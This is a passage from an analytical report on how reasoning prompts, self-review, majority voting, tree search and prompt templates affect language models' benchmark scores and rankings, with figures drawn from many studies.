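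| Model | Right at first | Self-Refine: repaired, spoiled | Reflexion: repaired, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 4, 3 | 3, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5, 3 | 5, 4 |
| o3-mini | 46 | 5, 4 | 2, 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 7, 6 | 3, 11 |

Across all eight combinations, the reviews corrected 34 wrong answers and made 40 correct answers wrong. The most lopsided result is DeepSeek-R1's net loss of eight problems with Reflexion, but a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time by chance. Wan and colleagues were comparing these methods with a new one of their own, so they had little reason to tune the existing ones.

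Some of the spoiled answers in such experiments may be scoring failures. A third review method, based on checklists, lowered o3-mini's score from 86.7% to exactly 0% on a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24. The model more likely stopped giving its answers in the expected form than lost the ability to do arithmetic.

*Think Twice* (2025) reports that reasoning models scored higher when asked to answer again in a second round. On average, accuracy rose by 3.9 points on AIME 2024 (to 76.7%), by 1.0 on MATH-500 (to 97.2%) and by 0.5 on GPQA Diamond (to 62.8%). The AIME gain is only about one problem in 30. These figures don't compare a second round with a vote over independent attempts that uses the same amount of computation.

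On science questions, models that answer without extended thinking become slightly less accurate when they review their work. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, reports that five such models worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 points. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised it for a nonexistent problem. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as the formula would predict, since the models had more right answers to spoil on easy questions.

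### When answers are easy to check

Reviews work much better when checking an answer is easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a task called SAT, which asks a model to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where no such check exists. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

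| Model | SAT: repaired | SAT: spoiled | Exam: repaired | Exam: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

The last row shows Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SAT rose from 97% to 100%, so a review can help even a strong model if it doesn't make correct answers wrong. The SAT and exam results are not perfectly comparable, because the models wrote a separate critique before revising their exam answers but not their SAT answers.

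On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 11.0% of the questions right at first. When it reviewed its work, it changed more than three quarters of those right answers (8.5% of all questions) to wrong ones. Many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses and then changes its answers will lose most of its lucky ones and gain new ones elsewhere, so it can seem to fix some answers and spoil others without really checking any.

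An outside tool can make checking reliable on tasks where the model can't reliably check its own answers. For the polar-coordinates problem from the first section, a short program could convert (3, π/2) back and compare the result with (0,3). If the tool never rejects a right answer, h is zero. Yang and colleagues show that with a perfect verifier, accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ(1 − a), which approaches 100% as long as the model has a constant chance r of repairing each error. Real tools are less reliable, because a program the model wrote may be based on the same misunderstanding of the question, and faulty code may pass a set of software tests. A score obtained with a tool measures the model and the tool together, so it isn't comparable with a score the model gets alone.

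### How often reflection changes an answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives more direct evidence of what its checks do. *First Try Matters* used a language model to find every point where a chain of thought reached a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. It covered 3,427 responses from each of eight models. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

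The table shows the accuracy of the first and final answers for three models that Wang and colleagues also used in their prompt experiments.

| Model | AIME 2024: first, final | AIME 2025: first, final | MATH-500: first, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3, 52.1 | 33.8, 35.4 | 85.2, 90.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7, 82.1 | 67.9, 70.8 | 92.2, 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6, 90.0 | 85.8, 86.2 | 95.2, 98.4 |

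Reflection added little on AIME. Its larger gains on MATH-500, of 3 to 6 points, are less certain. Human readers found that software had extracted about 6% of the answers incorrectly, which is enough to explain the gains if it sometimes recorded an unfinished expression as a first answer.

These results cover only checks made after a complete answer, but models also check intermediate steps. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied these checks in four open reasoning models on maths problems, using GPT-5 to label each step of the reasoning. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective. In Qwen3-8B's responses, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and the others mostly reconsidered the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks found no error.

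Checking can still be useful when few rechecks correct an error. If a response contains 20 rechecks and 5% of them catch an error, the model corrects one error on average, and a single uncorrected error can make the final answer wrong. The rate is also uncertain. Long and colleagues separately collected 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, and GPT-5 labelled about 30% of them as finding or correcting an error. The paper does not explain why this share is so much higher.

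Removing the checks is a better test of their value. Whenever a model began a recheck, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter. When they suppressed only the rechecks that seemed unnecessary based on similar past cases, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, but fell by 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. So most rechecks were unnecessary, but some prevented errors.

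Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked at the extra checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often make after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

They then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the response off after that answer, and added instructions and examples for deeper reflection. These directed the model to identify the cause of the error, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

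This shows that the models could often solve the problems, but not that the prompt would raise a benchmark score. Every case started from a wrong answer, so the experiment could not measure how often the prompt makes a right answer wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and the prompt repairs 69% of its errors, making 7.7% of the right answers wrong would cancel the gain. An instruction to look for the cause of an error may also itself reveal that there is one. The experiment did not include a comparison in which the models continued from the same point without the instructions, so some of the 43 repairs may have come from having another try.

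### Why another instruction adds little

Reinforcement learning seems to have improved models' first answers more than their ability to repair them. In *First Try Matters*, the accuracy of two models' first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points after reinforcement learning, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. Training on more examples of correction didn't help either. The researchers trained two small models on datasets in which the share of solutions with a corrected error ranged from 0% to 100%, and the models' chance of fixing a wrong answer stayed at about 4% to 6%.

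Repeated checks by the same model also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a model's first draft is right on 80 of 100 questions. Of the 20 errors, 8 are calculation errors and 12 are misunderstandings that no check catches. Each check corrects half of the remaining calculation errors but also makes 1% of the right answers wrong. On average, the first check corrects 4 answers and makes 0.8 wrong, for a gain of 3.2 points. The second gains about 1.2 points and the third only 0.2. A reasoning model has often checked its work several times before it replies, so an instruction to check again adds another of these later, less useful checks.

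This is consistent with the reflection-and-verification prompt, which lowered scores by 0.2 points on average. The effect can still differ between problems. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), success rates on some AIME 2025 problems rose sharply over several rounds of reflection, while rates on others stayed the same or fell.

An instruction may also change what a model writes without changing how it reasons. In *ReFlect* (2026), a Qwen model and Llama-3.3-70B had to write structured reflections as they worked, checking for contradictions and unsupported assumptions. About 90% of the reflections examined were boilerplate, such as a statement that nothing contradicted earlier steps. Reflection changed the course of none of Llama's runs and one of Qwen's 60, which went from one wrong answer to another.

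Making a model think for longer can help more than asking it to check its work. *s1* (2025) popularised adding "Wait" to keep a model thinking, and *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares several such words on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Adding a single "Critique" raised the model's score by 0.9 points on AIME 2024 and 0.6 on MATH-500. "Hmm", which isn't a request to check anything, raised the scores by 2.4 and 4.8 points.

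Newer models may check their work more effectively. Chen and colleagues found no link between the amount of self-monitoring in DeepSeek-R1's responses and whether the answer was right, but in responses from MiniMax-M2, a later model, right answers came with more self-monitoring. This is only a correlation, and none of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. If such a model already scores 96% on a test, a check that corrects 20% of its errors can add at most 0.8 points, and that gain disappears if the check also turns one in 120 right answers wrong.

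## Does asking a model for several solutions raise accuracy?

Asking for several solutions within one response has not reliably raised accuracy on maths and science tests. The multiple-solutions prompt changed scores by only a fraction of a point on average. Collecting separate responses and taking the most common answer usually raises the score. However, each extra response takes as much compute as the first, and voting can't remove errors that the model makes repeatedly.

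### Three methods and their costs

With the multiple-solutions prompt, the model works through several approaches in turn and then settles on a final answer, in a single response. If one solution takes 500 tokens, three take about 1,500, plus whatever the model writes to compare them.

Self-consistency sends the same prompt to the model several times, at a temperature above zero so that the responses differ. A program extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 responses per question, it raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) measured how many tokens such gains require. On 150 problems from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.9% with one response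 of about 536 tokens and 74.4% with a vote over 16 responses, which took 8,578 tokens.

Tree of thoughts is a search guided by a scorer. It builds solutions step by step and drops the weak ones before they are finished. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search works like this:

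1. The model proposes possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model rates each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over.
3. The software keeps the five best and asks the model for next steps from each, such as 10 − 4 = 6.
4. The cycle repeats until a step such as 4 × 6 = 24 uses up the numbers.

If each request returned eight candidates, the search would make 11 requests for steps (one at the start, then five in each of two rounds) and 264 ratings.

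| Method | Calls to the model | What decides the final answer | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approaches in one response | 1 | The model's own judgement | About 1,500 tokens for three 500-token solutions |
| Self-consistency | One per vote | A count | 8,578 tokens for 16 votes on a MATH-500 problem |
| Tree of thoughts | Many per step | The model's ratings of partial solutions | About 275 short calls for a Game of 24 |

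On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought, 9% with a vote over 100 chains, and 74% with the tree search. Extra tries alone don't explain the tree search's higher score. When Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of 100 chains was right, the score was 49%. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, and a search can discard a bad first step early.

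The Game of 24 suits this method unusually well because a model can often correctly predict whether the two or three remaining numbers will make 24. A half-finished AIME solution is much harder to rate. Mirzaei describes an earlier comparison that capped every method at 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question on tests including GSM8K and MATH. Self-consistency generally beat the other methods, including tree of thoughts. That study used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no error ranges. Its 20-call limit also ruled out a search as large as the one above.

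### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p, independently on each attempt. A majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, a majority vote over three attempts is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. Five attempts would give 68.3%. At p = 0.4, the probability for three attempts is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, so voting lowers accuracy. Voting makes the model's most common answer to each question more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right.

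When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, at least two of three attempts will be right 35.2% of the time. In another 43.2% of cases exactly one is right, which leaves a three-way tie, and a random pick succeeds a third of the time. Voting is therefore right 49.6% of the time, almost ten percentage points more than a single attempt. This favours voting on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, more than on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options.

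A benchmark score also averages over easy and hard questions, so voting can fail to raise it even when the attempts at each question are independent. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a set of two-option questions and a 30% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. Voting over three attempts raises accuracy on the easy half to 97.2% but lowers it on the hard half to 21.6%, for an average of 59.4%. If the model had a 60% chance on every question, voting would raise the average to 64.8%.

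*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found a similar split on GPQA Diamond, using 64 responses per question from two small models without reasoning training. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, and the averages rose only because of large gains on a few questions. The harm is less alarming than those percentages suggest, because these were mostly questions the models were already likely to miss. A large vote lowers accuracy where a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

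### Shared errors

Statisticians summarise the tendency of attempts to fail together with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the attempts always succeed or fail together. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the number of independent votes that N correlated attempts are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and adding more attempts can never raise the count above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is 0.375, so three attempts count as 1.7. The formula is only a rough guide to voting, because it describes how much less an average varies as attempts are added.

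Polling different models doesn't necessarily help, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

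Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models and compared their wrong answers on five tests. Two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same GPQA Diamond question matched 65% of the time with thinking off and 77% with thinking on. Wrong answers spread evenly over three options would match 33% of the time. Thinking raised the match rate in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that were limited to questions the model often missed in both modes.

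On MATH-500, a vote over eight responses added an average of 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four other models. But the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to fix, and the vote removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. At that rate, a model that already scores 96% would gain one point while using eight times as many tokens.

### Why approaches in one response are not separate votes

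When a model gives two solutions in one response, their agreement can be much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between separate responses, because the model writes the second solution with the first in view. If two independent attempts are each wrong 40% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time. If the first solution in a single response is wrong 40% of the time and the model repeats a wrong answer 80% of the time, both solutions give the same wrong answer in 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of responses.

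The approaches also start from the same reading of the question. If a model misreads the point (0,3) as (3,0), the distance formula and a sketch will both give r = 3 and θ = 0, and the two methods will appear to confirm each other. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes a related point about checking a model's answer at several stages of one chain of thought. Those answers depend on mostly the same earlier reasoning, so when that reasoning is wrong, they are all wrong.

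Writing approaches side by side may help the model notice a disagreement and investigate it, but this depends on how well it judges its own solutions. Mirzaei tested this judgment by drawing eight separate responses and either asking the model to pick the best or having a program choose the most common answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.0% when the model picked and 69.3% when the program did. The 7B model scored 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could be chance. The smallest model, at 1.5B, picked the first response on the list about three quarters of the time. With larger models, picking may well work better than counting, but the experiment didn't test any above 7B.

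### Do models produce different strategies when asked?

Asking a model for several solutions can't help much if it just rewords the same one. Yang and colleagues checked for this in *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of 80 contest problems in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower when asked for multiple strategies. They grouped human solutions from the website Art of Problem Solving into 217 strategies, and treated two solutions as distinct only if they relied on different decisive ideas.

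In one problem, the solver must count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One way is to split the towers into three cases by the colour left out and add 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another is to notice that each tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, because the missing cube can only go on top. That gives 9!/(2!3!4!), which is also 1,260. Reordering the three cases would not count as another strategy.

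| Model | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |

The models produced different strategies, but not many. Gemini averaged 2.3 valid strategies per problem and Claude 1.4, so on many problems Claude offered only one. Together, the four models found 81% of the human strategies and 50 valid ones that were not on the human list. Running the prompt two more times on 20 of the problems produced more strategies, but each run added fewer new ones.

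The human figure pools the work of a whole community, so a model that falls short of it may still show more variety than most individual solvers. Two language models, one of them GPT-5.4, did most of the labelling, and they agreed on the strategy 85% of the time before people settled the disputes. Single-solution scores were already near the maximum, so the study can't show whether variety helps a model solve problems it would otherwise miss.

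Nitarach tested variety on harder problems by giving different strategies to separate attempts and taking a vote among their answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems, with a programming tool. When every attempt used the standard prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures, in which some attempts had instructions such as to try small cases first or work backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that more diversity means worse performance, but with one run per mixture, these scores are indistinguishable from the baseline. They do rule out a large benefit fairly convincingly.

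Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the attempts' errors unrelated. The evidence is a correlation estimated separately for each problem. But the formula used always gives −1/(N−1) for N attempts, whatever the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the result can't show how much the errors overlapped.

### When a question has many right answers

Prompting a model to explore has a clearer benefit when the task is to find every valid answer. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built two such tasks in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*. In one, the model must find all conflict-free timetables that satisfy a set of constraints. In the other, it must find all subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 5, the valid subsets are {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The main measure was recall, the share of valid answers found, so a model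 that stops after two of these subsets scores 67%.

Models that reasoned only briefly tended to list a few answers and report high confidence that the list was complete. Adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer led these models to find more valid answers and raised the share of their answers that were correct. Raising the temperature hardly changed recall.

Guan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B 32 times per problem in its thinking mode and kept every distinct answer that appeared in any response. They call this voting, though it is not a majority vote. Recall rose from 10% to 50% on timetables and from 21% to 51% on subsets. On an AIME problem, the method would return a list of candidates, of which at most one could be right. The added sentence has the same limitation. In these tasks it is usually correct to hint that answers are missing, but on a question with one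 right answer the hint could just as easily lead a model to abandon a correct solution.

### Voting compared with reflection

*Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) compares voting with self-reflection on a small model without reasoning training, using questions from several fields. The abstract reports that voting over six responses raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points over a single answer. The results section shows only a rise from 56.2% to 64.9%, or 8.7 points, which is about the bottom of that range. Self-reflection, in which the model criticised and revised its answer, raised accuracy from 47.2% to 50.6%.

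Those two gains are hard to compare because the starting scores differ by nine points, as much as the gain from voting. Also, one language model chose the winning answer in each vote, another graded the results, and the paper gives no error ranges.

Mirzaei ran a stricter test, comparing methods on the same questions with the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% after three rounds of Self-Refine, which used 2,627 tokens. A vote among several answers, using the same number of tokens, scored 73.0%. A single response at temperature zero also scored 66.7% with about a fifth of the tokens, so the three rounds of criticism did not raise accuracy. Across three model sizes and two maths tests, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored lower than the vote in all 12 comparisons at equal token counts, although only some of the differences were statistically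 significant.

Voting helped less in a recent test on a newer model. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that a vote over 64 responses raised Qwen3-8B's average score across its tests from 50.0% to 52.2%, while a round of self-reflection left it at 50.1%. Every response already included an objection to the model's first answer and a revision, so self-reflection may have had less left to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found that gains on newer models levelled off early and sometimes reversed with many samples.

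The tests in this section can no longer show whether asking for several solutions raises the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026, because there are almost no errors left for a vote to correct. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations.

### Repeated runs on GPQA Diamond

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran nine models from 2024 and early 2025 five times each on GPQA Diamond. The best three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini, averaged between 76% and 78%. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, had the lowest best-of-5 (pass@5) score of the nine, but that score was within 3.5 points of the best model's average. The researchers take this as a sign that an ordinary model could nearly match the reasoning models if it were trained to recognise its own best answer.

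That conclusion is doubtful because lucky guesses also inflate scores under oracle selection. Five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76.3% of the time. A program that knew no science would therefore have reached about the same best-of-5 score as GPT-4o, and training it to select among its answers could not teach it the science. On AIME, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, a wide gap remained between the weakest model's best-of-5 score and the best model's average.

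A score that combines several attempts should be labelled with the number of attempts and the method of choosing the final answer, as OpenAI's AIME scores for o1 were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level maths test, at the top, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether it combines several attempts. The label matters even more if a product runs attempts in parallel and returns a single reply, because an evaluator who sends one prompt will record several attempts as one.

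## Can the choice of prompt change which model comes out ahead?

Changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models if their scores are close and the new prompt helps the lower-scoring model more. This happens often on single tests, but rarely between models whose scores are far apart. Many of the reported reversals come from prompts that changed the format of the answer rather than how the model reasoned.

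### When a prompt can reorder models

The score of model m with prompt p can be written as a sum of five terms:

$$Y_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mp}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, αₘ is how much better or worse the model does than average, and βₚ is how much the prompt raises or lowers scores in general. The term γₘₚ is the model-by-prompt interaction, the part of the prompt's effect that is particular to this model. The last term, εₘₚ, is random error. Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same prompt gives

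$$Y_{1p}-Y_{2p} = (\alpha_1-\alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1p}-\gamma_{2p}) + (\varepsilon_{1p}-\varepsilon_{2p})$$

When two models are compared under the same prompt, the mean and the general prompt effect cancel out. A prompt that lowers every model's score by ten points therefore doesn't change their order. The gap α₁ − α₂ is the same under every prompt, so the order can change only if the interaction and the error outweigh that gap.

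Wang and colleagues tested two small models with four prompts. Which model scored higher on AIME 2024 depended on the prompt, and the lead changes twice going down the table.

| Prompt | Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Leader, and lead in answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.3 | 48.3 | Nemotron, by 6 |
| Direct-solution | 41.7 | 43.3 | R1-Distill, by 2 |
| Reflection-and-verification | 47.5 | 50.0 | R1-Distill, by 3 |
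| Multiple-solutions | 55.0 | 48.3 | Nemotron, by 8 |

Nemotron got 14 fewer answers right with the direct-solution prompt, and R1-Distill got 6 fewer. If each had lost the average of 10, their order would not have changed. But Nemotron lost eight more than R1-Distill, which turned its six-answer lead into a two-answer deficit.

The difference of four answers either way could come from an interaction between prompt and model or from run-to-run noise, and we can't tell which from these data. Even if the prompts had no effect on the gap between the two models, the noise estimated earlier would give four measurements of that gap a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the observed standard deviation is 4.6.

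MATH-500 gives better evidence because it has 500 problems. R1-Distill led by 1.1 points with the default prompt, and Nemotron led by 2.0 with the direct-solution prompt. That swing of 3.1 points is about 2.4 standard errors, and probably more, because the standard error used here is an upper limit. But it is the largest of six swings, one for each pair of the four prompts, so it is only suggestive. On GPQA, R1-Distill led with every prompt, by 5.5 to 8.9 points.

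### Five prompts on a public leaderboard

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, looked for reversals on a larger scale. They started from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public leaderboard that normally gives every model the same fixed prompt. They tested six models on seven benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four sets of medical tasks. Each model faced five kinds of prompt:

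- HELM's usual prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction inside the template of DSPy, a software library for building prompts.
- The DSPy template with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
- A version with up to three worked examples, which a program chose by trying random sets.
- A version in which a program searched for both the examples and the wording of the instruction.

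With the best of the five prompts, the models gained about 6 points on average over HELM's prompt. Qwen3 4B, the smallest, gained 12.6 points, and o3-mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3. The order of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows the reversals that Aali and colleagues highlight, along with the GPQA scores, where the same model led by a wider margin. The ranges are 95% intervals.

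| Test | Model | HELM's prompt | Best of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1 ± 2.4 | 90.7 ± 1.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 84.2 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 ± 2.7 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| | o3-mini | 77.1 ± 3.1 | 78.4 ± 3.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 2.5 | 35.3 ± 3.0 |
| | o3-mini | 34.0 ± 2.9 | 34.7 ± 3.0 |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0 ± 4.7 | 64.1 ± 4.5 |
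| | o3-mini | 57.6 ± 4.7 | 68.4 ± 4.3 |

The GSM8K result is the most convincing reversal. GPT-4o's final lead of 6.5 points is more than four standard errors, though Gemini's earlier lead of 2.9 could have been chance. On MMLU-Pro, neither model has a clear lead with either prompt, so the change of leader means little. The growth of the GPQA gap from 0.6 to 4.3 points also means little. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is meaningless, but o3-mini lost a 13-point lead, which is far too large a change to be chance.

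MedCalc-Bench also shows how a prompt can help one model more than another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score from 21.0% to 35.3%, but o3-mini's only from 34.0% to 34.2%, presumably because o3-mini reasons before answering anyway. The comparison under HELM's prompt was therefore between a model that reasoned and one that mostly didn't.

Aali and colleagues kept the data for the automatic searches separate from the test questions. But they picked the best of the five prompts for each model using the reported test scores, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. This selection doesn't explain the three reversals, since all of them remain when every model gets the step-by-step prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o leads Gemini by 7.6 points on GSM8K, and Claude leads o3-mini by 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.1 on MedCalc-Bench.

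The top model changed with the prompt on only two of the seven benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench, and by margins that could be due to chance. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models ranked in the same order under each of the five prompts: o3-mini, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. Averaging largely cancels out gains that favour different models on different benchmarks.

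### Format and strategy

A new prompt can change how the model has to present its answer as well as how it reasons. Aali and colleagues used DSPy's template both with and without a request for reasoning, so their data allow a rough separation of the two effects. The table splits the change in GPQA score, in percentage points, into the change from switching to the template and the change from adding the request for reasoning.

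| Model | Score with HELM's prompt | Change from the template alone | Further change from asking for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0 | +5.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4 | +1.1 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | −3.8 | +10.8 |
| o3-mini | 57.6 | +9.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.4 | +15.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.3 | +0.9 | +14.8 |

Llama rose from 40.4% to 55.8% without any instruction to reason step by step, and adding the instruction made no further difference. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would credit the whole gain to step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over the six models, the template added 4.6 points and the request for steps 4.9. (Changes of less than about 6 points for a single model could be chance.)

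Changing the template alone reversed a ranking. GPT-4o led Llama by 5.1 points with HELM's prompt but trailed by 14.1 with the same instruction in the new template. Adding the request for steps narrowed its deficit to 3.3 points. The template change alone also produced the GSM8K reversal, with GPT-4o leading Gemini 84.6% to 77.3%, partly because Gemini's score had dropped by 6.7 points.

The template may have made the answers easier for the grading program to find, or it may have led Llama to write some working before its answer. We can't tell which from accuracy figures alone.

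Format probably distorts other scores in the study. On GSM8K, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 80.5% and 84.0% with the five prompts, and Qwen3 4B beat it with every prompt except HELM's. Claude is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic than a model with 4 billion parameters. Aali and colleagues capped outputs at under 200 tokens, so Claude's longer solutions may have been cut off, or the scoring program may have missed its final answers.

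However, the prompting strategy does affect the gap between models on some tasks. For MedCalc-Bench, the researchers also compared prompts with the same instructions and examples, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's average score from 8.7% to 21.7% and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%. Because it helped Qwen3 4B more, the gap between the two models shrank from 11.2 to 5.1 points.

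### How much is answer extraction?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. If a rewording leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a program that accepts only "B" marks a right answer wrong. Some models change their answer format more readily than others, so a rewording can seem to affect their ability more when it has changed only the format.

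One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and format, and scored the results in two ways. On multiple-choice tests, the rigid method compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, without having it write a response. In the other method, the model wrote a response and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct answer. With the rigid method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. With the judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.5 points.

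Hua and colleagues compared the model rankings from each pair of templates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the average correlations.

| Test | Models | Rigid scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
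| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes three stronger models that the rigid method didn't cover. Adding models that clearly outscore the rest makes any ranking look more stable. For the four models that both methods covered, the correlation is 0.50. A typical change of template therefore still reshuffled them more than swapping two pairs of neighbours would, which gives 0.6. The four models' scores may be too close for 198 questions to separate.

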